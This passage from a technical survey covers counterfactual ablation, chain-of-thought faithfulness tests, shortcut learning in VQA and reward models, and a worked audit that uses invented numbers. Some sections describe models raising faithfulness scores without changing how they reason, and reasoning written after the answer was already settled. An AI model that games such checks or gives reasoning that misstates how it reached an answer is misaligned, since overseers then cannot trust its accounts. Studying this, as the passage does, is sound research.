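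Paul and colleagues noticed that the reasoning for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer, and that models trained only on correct reasoning learned to copy it. FRODO's two terms don't prevent this copying. If the correct reasoning names the right answer and the counterfactual reasoning names the wrong one, a model can minimize both terms by copying the stated answer. The model also learns to give wrong answers when its reasoning is wrong, so the quality of its reasoning matters more. *LIFT* (2025) instead replaces single steps with irrelevant facts and trains on the examples where this changed the answer.

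### Does training on one test improve the others?

Each of these methods optimizes for one idea of dependence. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough comparison in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and scored them all with one test. They then trained the model either by fine-tuning on the best-scoring chain or by DPO, with the best chain as chosen and the worst as rejected. Finally, they measured the trained model on every test.

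Truncation, corruption, filler and paraphrasing are contextual tests, because they edit the text. The parametric test instead trains the model to unlearn the content of one step at a time, and measures the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. This takes about 20 minutes per example, against about five seconds or less for the other four. Another contextual measure, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that influence the reasoning with those that influence the answer. It was too slow for building training data, so it was used only for evaluation.

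The study covered Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (science questions) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). With two training methods, this gives 12 runs per test. The table, compiled from the paper's results, shows the number of runs in which each score improved.

| Trained on | Truncation | Corruption | Filler | Paraphrasing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
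| Truncation | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Corruption | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Filler | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Paraphrasing | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 |

Training improved the score it targeted in 29 of 30 cases with DPO and 26 of 30 with fine-tuning. Gains often, but not reliably, carried over to other tests. Training on corruption made answers less stable under paraphrasing in 8 of 12 runs. A model that simply becomes more fragile will score better on corruption, which rewards changing the answer when the reasoning changes, and worse on paraphrasing, which rewards keeping the answer the same.

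Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable target, but their counts support this only weakly. Training on contextual tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83 percent), and training on unlearning improved contextual scores, including CC-SHAP, in 47 of 55 (85 percent). The second count excludes Llama fine-tuned on LogiQA because it performed so badly, but the first includes it. With that setup included in both, the second rate would be 48 of 60 (80 percent).

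It is fairer to compare results on only the four contextual tests used for training. Unlearning improved them in 36 of 48 cases (75 percent), while training on one of the four improved the other three in 96 of 144 (67 percent). This advantage is small, and the unlearning test takes far more compute.

The changes were mostly small. On OpenBookQA, direct training on the unlearning test raised the share of steps that mattered by an average of 4.8 percentage points, and training on filler raised it by 4.0. Confidence intervals are available for two combinations of model and dataset, and 43 of 50 excluded zero in each, though some of these were clear losses. The intervals reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs. Average accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by 6.3 points with DPO and 7.8 with fine-tuning, while accuracy on LogiQA hardly changed.

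Merging the weights of two trained models produced much larger gains. For Llama on OpenBookQA, the truncation score was 0.12 before training, 0.15 after training on truncation, 0.17 after training on filler, and 0.38 after merging those two models. Answers also became less stable under paraphrasing, so part of the gain may again come from fragility.

### What the higher-scoring reasoning looked like

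Sun and colleagues also read Qwen's reasoning on OpenBookQA in the 20 cases with the largest gains for each contextual test. These cases covered 27 questions, 15 of which appeared under more than one test. For those 15, the reasoning usually fitted the answer better after training. For example, when asked what decaying vegetation makes possible, the model wrote before training that gasoline has no specific connection to decaying vegetation, then chose gas-powered motors. After training, it wrote that gasoline comes from fossil fuels, which form from decaying vegetation.

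A rationale can fit its answer better without being better reasoned. On another question, about which wheel would stop a car quicker, the model's first rationale supported dry brake pads, which was not an option, and its answer was "wet brake pads". After training, the model gave the same wrong answer, but its rationale supported it with the false claim that water "acts as a bonding agent". The truncation score rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

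Other gains suggest that a model can raise its score without changing how it reaches its answer. In two cases, the trained model stopped stating the decisive fact early and went through the options before drawing its conclusion. The researchers think this shows less after-the-fact justification. But truncation removes a third of the reasoning, so a model can also raise its truncation score just by stating the decisive fact later. In eight cases where only the corruption score rose sharply, training had removed repetition, which cut the average length from 899 to 730 characters and made a single wrong word do more damage.

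### Why dependence is not the same as faithfulness

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Editing the reasoning shows only whether the text affects what the model writes next.

An answer can depend on reasoning just because the reasoning contains it. If the text ends "so there are 12 knives" and an editor changes 12 to 15, a model may answer 15 without using the multiplication that led to 12. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) calls this answer leakage and finds the earliest point where the full correct answer appears in the reasoning. For math problems with whole-number answers, a program searches for the number. For other tasks, a language model looks for an explicit statement of the answer. Edits before that point are more informative, although a model may still correct them.

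A model can also give the same answer without its reasoning because it needs only the question. It may remember the answer or work it out internally, as it easily could with six times two. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting off the end of the reasoning generally disrupted answers less than inserting a wrong value, and that larger models were more robust to both. It leaves open whether that robustness comes from memory or from stronger internal reasoning.

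Sometimes the input contains the answer. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) examines tutoring systems whose prompts may include a private answer key. If an auditor truncates the reasoning but leaves the key in place, an early correct answer may come from the key rather than the partial reasoning, so the auditor has to hide the key too.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the information that determines the answer passes from the question through the reasoning rather than bypassing it. This suggests hiding the question and checking whether the reasoning alone is enough to produce the answer, as SelfCite does with cited sentences. However, reasoning that merely states the answer would also pass this test.

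Reasoning that improves accuracy can still misrepresent when the model settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine open models to estimate when each settled on an answer. That was often not when the answer appeared in the text, and the most common mismatch was that the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled.

None of these edits can reveal what the reasoning leaves out. A model may follow a user's suggestion, write an argument for the suggested answer without mentioning the user, and then answer according to that argument. Corrupting the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass the test even though it omits the suggestion that led to it. Comparing runs with and without the suggestion, as in the previous section, can reveal this influence.

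*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared several automatic measures with annotations of unfaithful reasoning in 633 chains. One measure tracked how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed when the researchers removed individual reasoning steps. It ranked an unfaithful chain above a faithful one 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Checking whether the final answer was wrong gave 70 percent, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Three measures were moderately informative when the final answer was correct. Most of the unfaithful reasoning was in chains with wrong answers, and no measure did detectably better than guessing on those.

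## Conditions for isolating a behavior, and controls that reveal shortcuts

Most of the failures described so far come from a few recurring faults, whether the missing part is a photo, a document or a remark. A set of counterfactual pairs isolates a behavior only if it meets five conditions:

1. The ablation removes only the targeted information. Anything else it removes or adds also affects the comparison, as when filling in the middle of a photo turned a man into a woman in the caption.
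2. The model treats the ablated input as lacking information, not as strange. Missingness bias breaks this condition. So did the noised photos that led LLaVA to answer "No", which gave visual contrastive decoding its shift toward "Yes".
3. Someone knows the right behavior on the ablated input. Otherwise training may teach a new error, as when a bird classifier learned to answer "landbird" for an empty lake.
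4. The compared responses differ only in the targeted behavior. Otherwise the model can learn whichever difference is easiest, which is why SelfCite had to balance the lengths of its citations.
5. The model can't satisfy the objective by detecting damage or by getting worse on the ablated input. Image pairs allow this degenerate solution, and an unbounded reward for the gap between two runs makes it more tempting, as PAPO's collapse showed.

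The first two conditions often conflict for images, because black patches look odd and infilling adds content. Deleting a whole remark from a prompt comes closest to meeting both.

The choice of operator also limits what a result means. Feder and colleagues list "consistency" among the assumptions behind any causal estimate. This assumption fails when a treatment has several versions with different effects and nobody records which version each case received. Their example is a forum profile icon that may be red or blue. Similarly, a photo can be removed by graying it out, replacing it with noise or blurring it, so a result obtained with gray photos applies only to that operator until someone tests another.

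### Edits that cover only part of the evidence

A model can learn the wrong lesson from a set of sound pairs if all the pairs change the same kind of thing. Joshi and He (2021) studied this problem in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, using texts that people had minimally edited to change the correct label. Such edits replace content instead of ablating it, but the argument also applies to ablation because it concerns whatever stays the same within a pair.

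Their examples come from natural language inference, where a model predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" produces a contradiction. If the editors only ever change verbs, each number word appears equally often with both labels, so the model can predict the labels without using the numbers.

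Joshi and He show this in a linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and each feature is a random number with variance 1 and mean $y\mu$, so a larger $\mu$ makes the feature more informative. Least-squares training then gives the weights

$$w = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lVert\mu\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the verb has $\mu = 0.6$ and the number word has $\mu = 0.8$, and both are sound evidence. Sentence length has $\mu = 1$, but only because of an accident in how people collected the data. The squared means add up to 2, so the weights are 0.20, 0.27 and 0.33 respectively, and the model relies most on length.

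Suppose we now add an edited copy of every example, with the label reversed and the verb feature changed to match. The number word and the length are the same in the original and the copy, so they no longer predict the label and their weights drop to zero. The table gives the weights for each choice of edits, and the resulting accuracy when length keeps, loses or reverses its relation to the label. The means are invented.

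| Edited features | Weights (verb, number, length) | Length as in training | Length uninformative | Length reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Verb only | 0.44, 0, 0 | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Number only | 0, 0.49, 0 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Verb and number | 0.30, 0.40, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Editing both valid features, the verb and the number word, gives the best possible weights for a model that ignores length. Nobody has to identify length as a problem first, which is the main attraction of counterfactual data. Editing only the verb also removes the reliance on length, but it makes the model underweight the number word. When length is uninformative, that model does worse than one trained without edits.

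In that case, partial edits do worse than none when the edited features have less than half of the sound features' total squared mean. Joshi and He put the limit at about 0.77 instead of 0.5 because their proof leaves out a term for the correlation between the edited and unedited features. Under their limit, editing only the number word (a share of 0.64) should hurt, but the table shows that it helps. The correction doesn't change their qualitative conclusion.

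For photos, the equivalent mistake would be to cover cutlery in every pair and never change a color, count or position. Large models aren't linear and have already learned a lot before this training, so the calculation shows a risk but doesn't predict its size.

The experiments show the same pattern. Joshi and He fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 ordinary sentence pairs and 700 edited versions, using one type of edit at a time. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on test examples made with four types of edit.

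| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed | Numbers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% | 69.9% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% | 66.3% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% | 71.3% |

Training on inserted words improved performance on insertions but hurt performance on everything else shown here. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because phrase replacement includes many kinds of change. The negation test has only 80 examples, so its figures are rough.

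Mixing in more ordinary data removed most of the harm. With 7,000 examples, a tenth of them edited, the model trained on insertions matched or slightly beat the model trained on ordinary data on every type of edit. Its advantage on insertions also shrank, to 78.9 percent against 78.1. On yes-or-no questions about passages, training on replaced words raised accuracy for every type of edit tested, so training on narrow edits doesn't always do harm.

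In Joshi and He's experiments, the variety of edits mattered more than the number of edited examples. When they kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added more types of edit, accuracy rose on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from other sources. When they added more edited data without controlling its variety, it beat ordinary data only up to about 2,000 examples. With edited data, BERT's accuracy on MNLI went from 59.7 to 60.2 percent, while the accuracy of RoBERTa, the stronger pretrained model, fell from 73.8 to 70.0 percent.

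Edits can also strengthen a spurious feature. People often insert "not" to turn a sentence into a contradiction. In ordinary data, most second sentences with a negation word are already contradictions, and the share was even higher in the edited data. On MNLI examples with a negation word but no contradiction, the model trained on edited data scored 55.7 percent, while the one trained on ordinary data scored 63.3 percent. Like a gray patch in a photo, the inserted "not" is a mark of editing that predicts the label.

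### A precedent from visual question answering

Visual question answering researchers ran into these problems in 2020, three years before DPO appeared. In their main benchmark, VQA-CP v2, the most common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data, so a model that has learned to answer "2" whenever a question begins with "how many" does badly on the test data.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, trained models on masked copies of the data. For the question "What color is the man's tie?", with the answer "green", the method (CSS) works as follows:

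1. It finds the objects in the photo whose names best match the nouns in the question and answer.
2. It estimates from gradients how much each object contributes to the probability of "green", and masks the smallest set that accounts for more than 65 percent of the total.
3. It has the model answer from the masked-out objects alone. If the model then gives "green" as a leading answer, the masked photo gets the target "not green".
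4. In other examples it leaves the photo intact and replaces the most influential word, such as "tie", with a mask token.

The target for the masked photo never specifies the right answer. If the model predicts all the accepted answers from the masked-out objects, that target is zero for every answer in the vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues added CSS to LMH, a method that already reduces the influence of answers a model can guess from the question. Accuracy rose from 52.45 to 58.95 percent on VQA-CP v2 but fell from 61.64 to 59.91 percent on the ordinary VQA v2 test. Most of the gain came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 69.8 to 84.4 percent. Accuracy on questions with other non-numerical answers rose 2.7 points. Adding CSS to a plain model without LMH raised overall accuracy by only 1.5 points.

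They also report that the objects with the most influence on an answer became more relevant to the question. However, they measured relevance with the same word-matching score they had used to select candidates for masking, so this isn't an independent check.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, then ran the control needed to test such claims. They studied HINT and SCR, which train a model to be more sensitive to the regions people consider relevant. They repeated the training with inverted relevance scores, so that the model learned to rely on irrelevant regions, and again with random scores. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP v2.

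| Regions favored in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The choice of regions made no detectable difference. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning the extra loss keeps the model from fitting the training data closely. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0 percent to between 69.6 and 75.9 percent. A model that relies less on which answers were common in training does better on a test where other answers are common. On VQA v2, where the common answers stay the same, accuracy fell from 64.4 percent to between 59.1 and 61.5 percent.

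One test of the explanation dropped the regions altogether and added a loss that pushes the score of every possible answer toward zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1 percent of the training data, the model reached 48.9 percent accuracy on VQA-CP v2. Models trained with the relevant regions were the most likely to base a correct answer on a relevant region, so the regions did have some effect on what the models relied on. Still, only 30 percent of HINT's correct answers and 20 percent of SCR's were based on a relevant region.

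Regularization may explain part of CSS's gain. Shrestha and colleagues didn't test CSS, but its masked examples sometimes have a target of zero for every answer, as their extra loss does. Other evidence suggests that regularization isn't the whole explanation. CSS improved LMH, which already corrects for common answers, but accuracy fell steadily when Chen and colleagues added SCR to LMH, so the regularization that SCR provides doesn't help such a model. Masking random objects would have been a better test. Chen and colleagues varied how many objects they masked, but they don't report that comparison.

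Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* that a test of visual grounding should be impossible to pass without relying on the relevant part of the image. On VQA-CP v2, a standard model answered 36 percent of the questions correctly with poor grounding and 14 percent correctly with good grounding. Three similar tests showed the same pattern. Changing which answers are common removes one shortcut but leaves others, so a higher score on these tests doesn't establish better grounding, and a model may improve its grounding without scoring higher.

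### Partial-input baselines

Before training their main model, researchers can check a dataset for shortcuts with a partial-input baseline, which is a model trained and tested on only part of each example, such as the question without the image. If the baseline does well, that part of the data contains a shortcut.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows that a dataset can contain shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline fails, because a shortcut may need two parts of the input together. The paper demonstrates this with a dataset that has one code word in the first sentence and another in the second. A with B meant that the second sentence followed from the first, A with F meant a contradiction, and A with D meant neither. Each code word appeared equally often with every label, so neither sentence alone helped predict the label, but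 a model that saw both could predict it from the pair of code words.

The same happens in real data. On SNLI, the sentence pairs that Joshi and He later used, a BERT model scored 88.3 percent with both sentences and 70.1 percent with only the second. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised the score from 70.1 to 74.6 percent. Researchers had been treating the examples that the second-sentence baseline missed as free of shortcuts, but the model solved 15 percent of them with the added noun. For instance, it predicted "contradiction" from the noun "camera" and the sentence "The young boy is crying", apparently because people in the training data smile at cameras.

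Ablation easily produces this kind of two-part shortcut. Suppose a dataset contains intact and gray photos. For intact photos, the chosen response is a description and the rejected one is "I can't tell". For gray photos, the two are swapped. Each response is chosen as often as it is rejected, and each photo appears equally often with both, so baselines given only the responses or only the photos do no better than chance. But a model can satisfy every pair by detecting whether the photo is gray, without using what the intact photos show.

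A successful baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that a model given the full input uses it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. Testing whether the model uses the cue requires changing the cue and checking whether the output changes, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) does.

### Reward models that barely need the image

The problem affects recent alignment data. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models, which score responses, on three sets of preference pairs about images. One set comes from POVID, whose rejected responses contain errors that GPT-4V added. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the chosen response on held-out pairs from the same set.

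| Images available | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| In training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Never | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A reward model that never saw an image was at most 1.7 points worse. In POVID, the added errors often came with descriptive details irrelevant to the question, and the models learned to penalize those details. Length explained little of the text-only models' accuracy, which fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets.

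The shortcuts didn't transfer to other datasets. Reward models trained with images averaged 91.4 percent accuracy on pairs from their own dataset and 68.1 percent on pairs from the other two. On the new data, they were on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. A gap that large suggests that the models were mostly judging the text, though some of those pairs may also be harder.

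The remedy trains a text-only reward model alongside the main one and uses its loss to weight each pair. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the main model's loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ for the text-only model's, the weight is

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}.$$

If the reward model's loss on a pair is 0.3 and the text-only model's is 0.1, the text-only model can easily rank the pair, and the pair's weight is 0.25. If the losses are 0.3 and 0.9, the weight is 0.75. Reweighting raised accuracy on other datasets from 68.1 to 78.5 percent and lowered it on the dataset the model was trained on from 91.4 to 90.2 percent. It also helped when the reward model selected the best of 64 answers. On MM-Vet, answers scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 when the ordinary RLHF-V reward model selected them, and 44.5 when the reweighted one did. The method doesn't require knowing the shortcut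 in advance, but it finds only shortcuts that the text alone contains.

Removing an input only at test time is harder to interpret. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) deleted the question from the input of reward models that score solutions to math problems. When one such model chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.5 percent with the question and 66.1 percent without it, compared with 64.4 percent with no selection. The paper concludes that questions matter little, but changing the numbers in a question altered the scores a lot, so the models did compare the question with the solution. A solution usually repeats most of the information in the question, so deleting the question removes little.

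### The order of controls

A few controls catch most of these problems. It makes sense to start with the data, because a fault there affects everything that follows.

The control that takes the least effort is a classifier that sees only the two responses and predicts which one is chosen. It should be trained on some questions and tested on others. Accuracy well above 50 percent means that the wording reveals the label, although part of that may be unavoidable for hallucination data, because rejected descriptions contain the objects that a language prior makes likely. If a reward model already exists, one can test a particular cue directly. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites only the formatting, length or tone of the chosen response and measures how much the reward model's preference changes.

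For input pairs, where both sides have the same response, the classifier should see only the images. It will nearly always detect a gray patch. Ye and colleagues avoided this by building pairs of scenes with labeled points. In one pair, the lowest point moves sideways, which changes the right answer from −1 to 6. They accepted a test set only if simple linear classifiers couldn't tell the two versions apart.

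The next step is to train the model with the targeted part removed from every example, then test it with that part restored. Any improvement came from something other than that part. Wang and colleagues trained Bunny this way, without images, and matched the result of ordinary DPO. Using reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues got 65.4 percent on MathVista, a set of visual math problems, after training with blank images and 61.9 percent after training with real ones. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) traced such gains on physics problems to the remaining text, since the gains shrank as the researchers deleted more of it.

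This control measures what a model can learn from the data without the ablated part of the input. It doesn't show what a model trained on the full data learned, because the two models could reach similar scores in different ways.

After training, an irrelevant ablation of equal size tests whether the model is just detecting damage. If covering the knife changes the answer and covering an equal area of tablecloth doesn't, the model is responding to the missing knife and not to the patch. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) reports this pattern for Qwen3.5-4B on questions about small details. Accuracy was 37.0 percent with the relevant region masked and 59.2 percent with an equal area masked elsewhere, 1.1 points below the score for intact images. The gap between the two masked conditions was widest for the smallest regions, so the amount of damage doesn't explain it.

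Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Vanishes*, used the control to check a training method for medical models. A small model learns from a large one how much its answer should depend on the evidence. Write $m$ for the log probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, and $D = m(x) - m(x')$ for the drop in this margin when the evidence is masked. The loss is

$$\max\!\big(0,\; \rho D_T - D_S\big)^2,$$

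where $D_T$ is the large model's drop, $D_S$ the small model's, and $\rho$ a constant such as 0.5. (Negative values of $D_T$ count as zero, and very large ones are capped.) If the large model's drop is 6, the target is 3. A small model with a drop of 1 has a loss of 4, and one with a drop of 3 or more has no loss.

The small model can still reach the target by getting worse on masked images, but unlike with PAPO's bonus, it gains nothing by going past it. On questions about retinal images, masking the relevant region lowered the margin by 2.02 more than masking a random region of the same size. After ordinary training on the large model's answers, the difference was 0.79. Accuracy on intact images differed by only 0.11 points between the two training methods. The loss never used the random masks, so they gave an independent check that the model hadn't just become sensitive to masks in general.

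A model trained with gray patches may depend on the right region but recognize its absence only when the region is gray. Testing the model with removal operators not used in training, such as crops, blur or a swapped photo, shows whether the behavior carries over. Joshi and He similarly tested models on edits they hadn't trained on. For pathology images, Lan and colleagues kept a range of such tests, including gray, noise, blur, shuffled blocks and swapped images.

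Finally, evaluations should report the scores for full and ablated inputs separately. Suppose a model scores 60 percent with the photo and 40 percent without it before training. If the gap grows from 20 to 40 points after training, the new scores could be 80 and 40 percent, or they could be 60 and 20 percent, which is the degenerate solution.

A single benchmark score can hide a decline in the same way. In two runs, Ye and colleagues trained a 3B model for 400 steps on geometry questions with real images. Accuracy on such questions rose from 17.5 percent to 43.6 and 45.3 percent. They also tested the model on pairs of plots that differ in one point. A pair counted only if both answers were right, so a model that ignores the image scores zero. That score fell from 45.5 to about 41 percent.

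### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a team wants a model to name the object to the right of a plate, and to say "I can't tell" when the object is hidden. The team has 5,000 photos and a copy of each with a gray patch over the object. All the figures below are invented.

For each intact photo, the chosen response is the right answer, and the rejected one is the model's guess when shown the covered copy. For each covered photo, the chosen response is "I can't tell" and the rejected one is the same guess. A classifier given only the responses identifies the chosen one in 88 percent of held-out pairs. It can do this for half of the pairs because "I can't tell" is always chosen, and for many of the rest because the rejected guess is usually "fork".

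The team therefore uses the same two responses for both photos. With the intact photo, the right answer is chosen and "I can't tell" is rejected, and with the covered photo the roles reverse. A classifier that sees only the responses can no longer do better than 50 percent.

In the run with every photo blank, the two inputs are identical and demand opposite preferences. If $d$ is the model's DPO preference for the answer over "I can't tell", the combined loss is

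$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$, where training starts. The model learns nothing, so the data pass this control as well. The team then trains on the real pairs and tests the model on 1,000 new photos.

| Test photo and response | Before training | After training | After revising the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact: right answer | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| Intact: "I can't tell" | 2% | 1% | 3% |
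| Patch over the object: "I can't tell" | 8% | 91% | 84% |
| Equal patch elsewhere: "I can't tell" | 3% | 74% | 6% |
| Object cropped out: "I can't tell" | 7% | 15% | 66% |

The first training run succeeds on the intact and covered photos. But the model also declines to answer 74 percent of the time when the patch covers an empty part of the table, and it rarely declines when cropping removes the object, so it has learned to detect gray patches. This is the two-part shortcut from the work on partial inputs, which neither the classifier nor the run with blank photos could reveal.

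The revised data include photos with a patch elsewhere, for which the correct answer remains the chosen response. The team also now hides some objects with blur or infilling, and reserves cropping for the test. The model now declines far less often when the patch is irrelevant and far more often when the object is cropped out. The remaining difference between 84 and 66 percent may mean that the model still relies partly on visible damage, or only that a missing object is harder to notice when it lies beyond the edge of the photo.

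Accuracy on intact photos hardly changed, so the model learned when to decline but did not get better at recognizing objects. Teaching it to recognize them better would require rejected responses that name the wrong object, and then the wording could again reveal which response was rejected. To prevent that, each object would have to be the right answer for some photos and the rejected answer for an equal number of others.
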